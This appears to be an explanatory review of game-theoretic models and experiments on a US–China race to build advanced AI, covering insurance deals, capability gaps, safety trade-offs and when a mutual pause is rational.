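States may also doubt that anyone can win. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries tend to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible and not worried enough about catastrophe. The leader becomes self-confident and the follower becomes desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under more conditions, because neither country is sure that a sprint would succeed. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

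The researcher Eric Drexler thinks states will probably remain uncertain for a long time about how an AI race will turn out. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he points out that researchers are pursuing many approaches at once, some of them in secret. AI is also starting to automate its own development, which makes progress faster and its direction harder to predict. Even a state with better AI could not be sure of an advantage in war, since systems that work well in controlled conditions often fail against an adversary. He concludes that no state can justifiably be confident of winning, and that this makes arrangements that benefit all sides more attractive.

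Drexler is more certain about the long run. He expects advanced AI to enormously expand what people can design and build, whoever develops it first. If he is right, states can be confident that there will be a great deal to share but unsure who would win it, which is when insurance is most valuable.

He also worries that if the uncertainty ended, a state that believed it was losing might see this as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons. This would give even a likely winner another reason to share, because a follower that could respond this way has bargaining power. But news of a decisive lead could also provoke an attack before anyone had time to negotiate.

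Drexler's argument is in some tension with the case for signing early. He suggests that states could begin with small cooperative steps while still competing, then cooperate fully once the risks and opportunities are clearer. But by then it may also be clearer who is going to win. Some of the uncertainties he lists, such as what a state's spies have stolen, also concern facts known to one side but not the other, which could make a deal harder.

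### When both sides are not equally uncertain

Insurance works best when neither side knows more than the other about who will win. A government that secretly expects to win will refuse an equal split, while one that secretly expects to lose will be eager to sign. Each may therefore suspect that the other is willing to sign only because it expects to lose. If China offered generous terms, American officials would have to ask whether Beijing wanted insurance or had just learned that it was behind.

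The two countries also do not start from even odds. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that each side's incentive to sign may depend sensitively on that gap. It is unclear how much a seven-month lead improves the American chance of winning. If that chance is 70%, the two sides in the insurance example still have a gain of 42 to share, but at 90% the gain is only 18.

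Governments may also be overconfident. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each will demand at least $81 of the $100 in Fearon's example, and no deal is possible. Overconfidence can also reverse the Hirshleifer effect. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win and expect to make $90 each from betting, they will pay for the race together. Two overconfident governments might similarly welcome a test of strength before negotiating, because each expects the result to help it.

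A shared danger can make a deal possible between overconfident rivals. Suppose each still thinks it would win 90% of races that did not end in ruin. With a 20% chance of ruin, each demands about 52 out of 100, slightly more than an equal split would give it. With a 22% chance, each demands about 49, so both would accept an equal split. But this works only if both governments believe in the danger.

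Some evidence suggests that overconfidence can fade. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition in AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the people who run it report that players usually start out fairly confident in their beliefs about future progress and come to appreciate the uncertainty as they play. However, this is only the organisers' impression, and players have less at stake than national leaders.

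### Leaders who would rather gamble

The insurance motive also depends on leaders being risk-averse. If the two countries valued every unit equally, an even chance of winning 100 would be worth the same to each as a sure 50, and a deal would have no insurance value. If competing carried a 20% chance of ruin, a deal that removed that risk would still gain them 20 between them, whatever their odds of winning.

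*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They may do so because they dread losing rather than because they enjoy gambling. In that case, a treaty that reliably kept both countries level could appeal to them more than a race, but they would refuse one that they thought would leave them behind.

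### When the winner wants to renegotiate

Not knowing who will win makes it easier for countries to sign an agreement that insures them against losing, but it doesn't help hold the agreement together once they learn who is ahead. Suppose the countries agree to an equal split when each has an even chance of winning a race, and one later learns that it would probably win. In the example without danger, that country does better by breaking the deal once its chance of winning exceeds 71%. If the race carries a 20% chance of ruin, the threshold rises to 88%.

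The uncertainty about who will win might end quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which two economies follow the same accelerating curve, one a single step ahead of the other. The leading economy is about 20 times larger at one point, and about 150 times larger one step later. A follower that looked like a serious competitor when it signed an agreement could soon have little to bargain with.

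A treaty can be designed to reduce the temptation to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns devices in AI chips that could enforce agreed limits, considers a state deciding whether to break an agreement and restart the race. Defecting would improve that state's chance of winning, but both sides would lose the agreement's reduction in catastrophic risk. The most stable agreement is therefore the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning. In the example, a pause that kept the two programmes level might leave a defector with a chance not much better than even, well below the 88% it would need to justify defecting.

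Advanced AI might make promises easier to keep. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two nations could verifiably constrain their automated militaries to obey a treaty. Such technology may arrive too late for an agreement that states need to sign before they know who will win.

### Prizes that are hard to divide

The example assumes that the countries can split the prize in any proportion. They could probably do this with money, computing power or access to AI services. They could not split military supremacy, because only one country can have it, though a treaty could prevent both from gaining it. A country promised 20% of the world's wealth might also worry that a rival with the other 80% would be strong enough to take the rest.

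The countries could instead try to build one system together. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two countries deciding whether to share ownership of a very powerful AI. If they cannot agree on what policy it should follow, each may prefer to build its own, and the resulting race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. The paper's first author wanted to encourage research on AI designs that would be easier to own jointly.

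Dividing future wealth may not settle some existing disputes. The organisers of Intelligence Rising mention China's position on Taiwan and the conflict between North and South Korea, and do not know whether the risks of AI would make governments more willing to compromise on either.

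## What learning the size of the gap does to an unregulated race

In the previous section's examples, a race had a fixed 20% chance of ruining both countries. In practice that chance depends on how many precautions the countries take, and each may take more or fewer once it learns how far ahead or behind it is. A change in that chance matters to negotiators because it changes their countries' outside options.

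### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Their model allows any number of teams, but two countries are enough to show how it works:

- Chance gives each country a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each country chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
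- A country's score is its capability minus its safety level. The country with the higher score wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The loser's safety level has no effect on this.
- If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

A country with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

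Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a country's score, the same as one extra unit of capability. If *μ* is large, the two countries' capabilities will usually be too far apart for this to change who wins, but if *μ* is small, it easily can.

Suppose neither country knows its own capability or its rival's. They choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. If one country cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by *εes*/*μ*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The two effects cancel when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*).

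When each country knows only its own capability, a strong country can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak one takes more risks. The stronger country still wins, so disasters happen when both are weak and even the winner has taken risks.

When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, *Δ*, matters. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − *Δ*. Doing so would give the follower slightly less than *s* − *Δ*, while accepting defeat would give it (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to *Δ*/*e* before the follower finds it worthwhile to overtake. If the leader is only just ahead, it must give up almost all precautions to stay there.

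For two countries, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues simplify to these:

| What the countries know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | *μ*/2*e* | 1 − *μ*/2*e*, or 0 if *μ* is at least 2*e* |
| Only their own, *x* | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2*μ*/[3(1 + *e*)] if *μ* is below 1 + *e*; otherwise (1 + *e*)²/3*μ*² |
| Both, which differ by *Δ* | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/3*e* if *μ* is below *e*; otherwise *e*/*μ* − *e*²/3*μ*² |

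### A case in which openness doubles the risk

When *e* = 1 and *μ* = 3, both countries take full precautions if neither knows any capabilities, so there is no risk of disaster. If each country knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4/27, or about 15%. If both capabilities are public, it is 8/27, or about 30%.

With private information, a country cuts corners only if its capability is below 2. Both countries are below 2 in four races out of nine, and the average risk in those races is about 33%. With public information, the leader cuts corners whenever the gap is below 1. That happens in five races out of nine, and the average risk in those races is 53%.

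Openness can make a race more dangerous or safer, as two examples show. If the capabilities are 2.4 and 2.3, both countries are strong enough to take full precautions as long as neither knows the other's capability. Once they discover that the gap is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 90%. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the stronger country would choose a safety level of 0.6 without that knowledge, but it can take full precautions once both know that the gap is 1.1.

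Which effect is larger depends on the enmity and on how much capability matters:

| Enmity, *e* | Maximum capability, *μ* | Risk, neither known | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public information is less risky than private information when *μ* is below a threshold that depends on enmity, *e*. When *e* is below about 0.62, the formulas give a threshold of (2*e*² + 2*e* + 1)/(3*e*), which is about 1.67 when *e* is 0.5. The threshold is about 1.44 when *e* is 0.9. When *e* is 1, public information is never less risky.

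In this model, ignorance of both one's own capability and a rival's is never more dangerous than the alternatives. But governments could hardly choose it as a policy, because they cannot easily forget what they know about their own programmes.

### When the better programme can lose

In the race above, a lead of any size guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but let the follower win by luck. A country's performance is its capability minus its safety. A country whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m*, the decisiveness of the race, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 3, 73% when *m* is 10 and almost 100% when *m* is 100. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

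When countries in an unregulated race learn that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has little reason to fear being overtaken. But if they learn that they are close, they cut their precautions sharply.

Decisiveness mainly changes the second effect. Two countries that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/*me*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, solving the model gives these chances of disaster:

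| Decisiveness, *m* | Equal capabilities | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 9% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

When the leader is ahead by 1, it takes full or almost full precautions in both the more and the less decisive race, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from a reckless follower that wins by luck. When the countries are equal, the risk is three times as high in the more decisive race, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

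As decisiveness falls, countries that know they are close to their rivals quickly become more careful. Countries that know only their own capability do so more slowly, because a weak one still does not know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks. In one example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and riskier above that. At *m* = 6, a country with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

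Openness may add little risk even in a very decisive race. At the same values of *μ* and *e*, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether information is private or public.

Even in a completely decisive race, therefore, openness is dangerous only if *μ* is above the threshold given earlier. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a higher threshold, with a cube where these formulas give a square.) The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the second mostly adds luck to the first paper's model and finds that openness becomes less dangerous as luck matters more.

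Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the countries know. A country bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions but now gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer.

### How decisive is a race?

Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are developing a new version of an existing technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer of what building a bomb would require, and secrecy and spending increased sharply.

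If AI follows this pattern, governments might reduce the danger by sharing information about capabilities early in a race and keeping it private near the end. But they may disagree about which stage they are in. Drexler's picture of many competing approaches, some of them secret, implies low decisiveness. A government that thinks whoever has the most chips will win would expect high decisiveness. It may also cut corners simply because it thinks its rival expects a decisive race.

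The size of the gap is equally open to interpretation, because the models measure it against what a country could gain by dropping its precautions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a seven-month American lead. If China could save a year by abandoning all safety work, that lead would be a gap of about 0.58. In a completely decisive race with an enmity of 0.5, the United States could then take full precautions. With an enmity of 0.9, its safety level would be about 0.65, which leaves a 35% chance of disaster. If abandoning safety work would save China only three months, the same lead would be a gap of more than 2, and the United States could take full precautions at either level of enmity.

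### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, including the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet missile counts might have prevented this race.

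The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the world that the Soviet Union was ahead, but not by much, and the United States, which had not been in a hurry, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. Most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knew they were too far behind the nuclear powers to gain much by racing.

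These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and some details count against it. After the United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead in missiles, it kept building them and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Knowing that a rival is far behind may give a government room to be more careful, but the government may not use it.

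### Followers within reach of the leader

A wider gap can be more dangerous than near-parity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race over time. Each country gradually learns more about the technology, partly by luck, so a follower may catch up. In every period, either country can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries.

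The follower waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to win even by cutting corners. The danger then rises if it catches up, as in the models above. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may deploy a risky version because this is its only chance of winning. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the follower no longer needs to take such a big risk to win.

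Learning that a rival has caught up is not necessarily bad news for a government. If the two are bitter rivals, it may be more worrying to learn that the other is behind but close enough to win by taking a large risk. The United States and China are probably closer to this case than to a race between countries that would tolerate each other's victory.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the danger. If researchers make a powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, a country that would have waited may decide to deploy it. A large enough improvement still reduces the overall risk.

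### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an unregulated race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each participant chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

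Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might lose everything. The risk of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time and had a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group.

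The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern in that analysis was retaliation, with the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe more than twice as high when the rival had just done so.

The effect of position was weaker. If both participants had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The reduction was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). If a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate instead linked a larger lead to more Unsafe choices. Position is also hard to separate from a participant's general tendency to choose Unsafe, because the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the rival.

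Every participant in the experiment could see both players' progress throughout, which is the main limitation for judging the effect of information. The experiment shows how people respond to a visible gap, but not whether they would have been more careful without seeing it. A version that hid the rival's progress from half the pairs would test the theory more directly. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

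### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its pattern of choices was different. People differed from one another far more than most models varied from one race to the next.

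The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while the gap best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a taste for risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Such results provide little evidence of how governments would behave, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q could also change its choices. A government that used language models to simulate a race with a rival might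 therefore get answers that depend on which model it used or how it described the race.

### How the gap affects a bargain

Armstrong and colleagues mention that an agreement could stop countries from cutting corners, but do not model one. To add one to their race, suppose both capabilities are public, the enmity is 0.5, and both countries promise to take full precautions. If they keep the promise, the leader wins safely and gets a payoff of 1, and the follower gets 0.5.

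| Gap, *Δ* | Chance of disaster without a deal | Joint gain from a deal | Follower's gain from secretly breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level in an open race would be only 0.2, so the leader would get 0.2 and the follower 0.1. Both would get far more from the deal. But the follower could secretly lower its own safety level to just under 0.9, overtake the careful leader and get about 0.9 instead of 0.5. With a gap of 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.6 to overtake, and would gain only 0.1.

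News that two countries are nearly level therefore makes a deal more valuable but more tempting to break. If the leader expects the follower to cheat, it will cut its own precautions, and both will be back in the unregulated race.

The punishment for cheating grows with the temptation. Suppose that if inspectors catch the follower, the open race resumes with the same gap. With a gap of 0.1, the follower gets 0.9 if it cheats successfully, 0.1 if the inspectors catch it and 0.5 if it complies. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 50%. With a gap of 0.4, the payoffs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and the required chance is again 50%. In this model, the required chance equals the enmity, whatever the gap. However, the calculation assumes that the inspectors catch the follower before it overtakes, which may be harder when it has less ground to make up.

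Countries that exchange information about their capabilities to reach a deal also change the race they will face if the talks fail. In the example with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 3, the exchange doubles the risk of disaster in an open race, from 15% to 30%. If a deal would remove the risk but is impossible without the exchange, sharing information lowers the overall risk only if it leads to a deal more than half the time. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, sharing information would lower the risk even if the talks failed.

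Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Disclosure may also allow a different sort of deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if it shows one country is too far behind to win, the leader could offer to share technology or make payments if that country stays out of the race.

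## Beliefs about the danger and the prize

In the races described so far, both governments knew what winning was worth and how likely a disaster was at each level of safety. Real governments have to estimate these things, and they may disagree even if each knows everything about the other's programme.

### Why the prize and the danger may come together

Katzke and Futerman start from the premise that a government has a reason to race only if it believes superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, so that coming second would threaten its survival. A government that expected only faster economic growth could let a rival build superintelligence first and catch up later.

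Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast near the end of the race, because rivals could match slower progress or stop it by force. The resulting system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which protects even a country that would lose a long war.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that believes all this should also expect a race to be very dangerous. Its rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Very fast progress would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of something stronger than every army would be catastrophic. Even if the government kept control of the system, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home.

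A rival that had not noticed how important superintelligence was might not attack a government's project to build it, but then the government would have no rival to race against. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too large to hide. A rival that expected to win the race might hold off too, but a race that close would leave no time for safety work.

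They conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%, compared with 44% in the trust dilemma described earlier. These numbers are illustrative, so they are not evidence that real governments would need so little reassurance.

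### A government that thinks it can win safely

A government could accept what Katzke and Futerman say about the prize and still doubt the danger. Fast progress makes a system harder to control, but it does not mean control would fail, and they take no position on how likely failure is.

Even a government that takes the danger seriously may decide to race. In an example from the same paper, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It decides to build anyway because it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control.

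It would change its mind and hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of China going ahead was only 5%. It would also hold back if new research raised its estimate of the risk of losing control from 10% to 25%, even if it learned nothing new about China. The example therefore fits a trust dilemma, but awareness of the danger is not enough to produce restraint.

### Does fear matter once a race has begun?

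Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a possible disaster stops mattering once a race is under way. In his model, each of two countries decides whether to deploy a powerful AI first or let its rival do so. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it.

Suppose a working system is worth 100 to the country that deploys it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each country 1,000. (These numbers are illustrative, not Tan's.) A country that deploys first can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. If it lets its rival deploy, it can expect −200. Deploying first is better by 70, although both countries would be better off if neither deployed.

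If the loss from a disaster were 10,000 instead, the two figures would be −1,930 and −2,000. The difference is still 70, because both figures include the same expected loss from a disaster. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not attack can avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

On this view, a frightening accident would not slow the race, because it would not change the reward for being first. But Tan reaches this result by assuming that the rival will deploy if the country waits. A country certain of this would race in a trust dilemma too, so the result is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's argument, which concerns governments that can still make a deal. Those governments would need to agree before either concludes that the other will deploy regardless.

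Fear of a disaster can even make a race worse if each government thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country believes its own system has an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival deploy is now worth −300, so deploying first is better by 170 instead of 70. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000, deploying first would be better by 1,070. Tan calls the extra incentive a saviour premium. It equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the perceived difference in safety, so a government that fears a worse disaster has more reason to hurry.

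Two governments can both believe this about each other, but they cannot both be right. Tan's examples are company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have defended competing at the frontier partly by claiming that others would be less responsible. It is unclear whether heads of government reason the same way. If they do, comparing safety methods might help. Evidence that both systems were equally safe would remove the saviour premium. If a country learned that its own system was the 70% one and its rival's the 80% one, it would prefer to let the rival deploy, because going first would be worth −240 and waiting −200.

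### How bad would a disaster have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, puts numbers on how much fear a pause requires. Two countries each choose whether to race or pause, and their choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where it does not matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
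- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, makes the better programme less certain to win.

A country that races moves 0.15 ahead of where it would have been, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a disaster in which both countries lose *C*. There is no such risk if a country that paused wins. A "pause" in this model therefore means developing superintelligence more slowly and with full precautions. One country still wins in the end, so a pause differs from a treaty under which neither builds superintelligence.

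The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of about 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In an older survey, experts gave a 31% chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. The questions were about advanced AI in general, so the answers do not show how much a race would add to the danger.

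Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. Both countries may race, both may pause, or they may be in a trust dilemma. The leader may also pause while the follower races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the follower sees a chance to overtake. Their formulas give these ranges for *C* when the winner takes everything:

| Outcome | Countries level, *σ* = 0.1 | Countries level, *σ* = 0.2 | Leader ahead by 0.2, *σ* = 0.1 | Leader ahead by 0.2, *σ* = 0.2 |
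|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 | Below 1.4 | Below 0.7 |
| Trust dilemma | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Never |
| Only the leader pauses | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 2.2 | Above 3.6 | Above 1.6 |

When the countries are level and *σ* is 0.1, a mutual pause can hold if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A government that equated losing control with extinction would presumably put *C* much higher. If it put *C* above 8.9, it would pause even if it expected its rival to race.

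Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers every threshold in the table, so pausing is rational in more cases. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They leave uncertainty about a rival's lead to later work, but expect that it would also favour a pause. However, the race models in the previous section suggest that uncertainty about a rival's lead can increase or reduce the danger.

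The formulas do not quite match the description of *σ*. In them, one of the two countries always wins, and a higher *σ* only makes luck more important, as lower decisiveness does in the previous section, so racing does less to improve a country's chance of winning. If there were a 50% chance that nobody could build superintelligence, the expected gain and the expected harm from racing would both halve, and the choice would stay the same. Doubt about whether the technology is possible would favour a pause mainly because racing is expensive.

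### Doubting the size of the risk or the prize

In the same model, the less likely a government thinks disaster is, the higher *C* must be before it will join a mutual pause. Suppose the two countries are level, *σ* is 0.1 and racing brings the same gain in speed. If the government thinks racing carries a 5% chance of disaster, *C* must be at least 6.8. If it thinks the chance is 1%, *C* must be at least 38. A government may therefore agree that losing control would be terrible and still race because it thinks such a loss is very unlikely.

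Beliefs about the prize matter too. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold for a mutual pause between level countries falls from 1.6 to 0.8, about the same effect as doubling *σ*. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of how long a lead would last. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the leader's advantage disappears, as has happened with earlier technologies. In the second, the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, might keep its lead permanently. A government that moved from the second view to the first would have less reason to race, even if it learned nothing about the danger.

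Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly recognise the danger. They cite polls, warnings from researchers, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But the polls cover only the public, mostly in the United States, and a government can fund a safety institute while trying to win. Roussel and colleagues also say that competition still dominates.

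### What RAND's models take for granted

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND in June, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a series of increasingly complicated games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Root then adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create the conditions for the two to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

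In a standard prisoner's dilemma, both players know all the payoffs, but neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Shared risks can make cooperation attractive in such a game because both players recognise them. If one government overlooked these risks, it would still think it was playing the original prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make this assumption explicit in an earlier RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it about the benefits and risks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, *c*, when AGI arrives.

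Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the country that develops it first and 2 to the other, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. These illustrative numbers give the following payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to the baseline** | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

This is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2 and a trust dilemma if *c* is above 2.

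Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also matter. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Suppose *c* is 1, so that accelerating against a careful rival is worth an extra 1 if AGI arrives, while keeping to the baseline earns an extra 0.1 in each year that it does not. If the countries must each choose one pace and stick to it, restraint can hold only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is below about 9%. Two governments that concluded AGI was close might therefore abandon a pause, even if they learned nothing new about each other.

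### When only one government is afraid

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading AI nations come to understand the risks of a race. It may not be enough for only one of them to understand. Suppose country A believes that *c* is 3 and country B believes it is 1. B sees a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates. If A knows this, it can expect a payoff of 1 from keeping to the baseline and 3 from accelerating, so it accelerates too, just as it would if it did not understand the danger. By its own estimate, mutual restraint would have given it 6.

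This happens partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country exposes both to the full harm. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins, so a sufficiently frightened country may pause alone, though it gains little by doing so. If the countries are level and *σ* is 0.1, a rival that keeps racing wins 82% of the time, so pausing lowers the chance of disaster only from 15% to about 12%.

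The outcome can be just as bad if both governments are afraid but neither knows the other is. Suppose both believe *c* is 3. Each should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. If each assumes the other sees only the prize, both will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for ways to establish common knowledge of the risks, as well as to verify what each country is doing. Governments could discuss what they fear without revealing their chips or training methods, so this might be less risky for them than discussing their strength.

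Rival governments may not believe each other's warnings, though. A government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as a weak country has a reason to claim that it is strong. Publishing experiments that the rival can repeat would be more convincing than a warning. Slowing down first would be too, because the government would be giving up progress, but it would show only that the government was afraid, and its rival might think the fear was mistaken.

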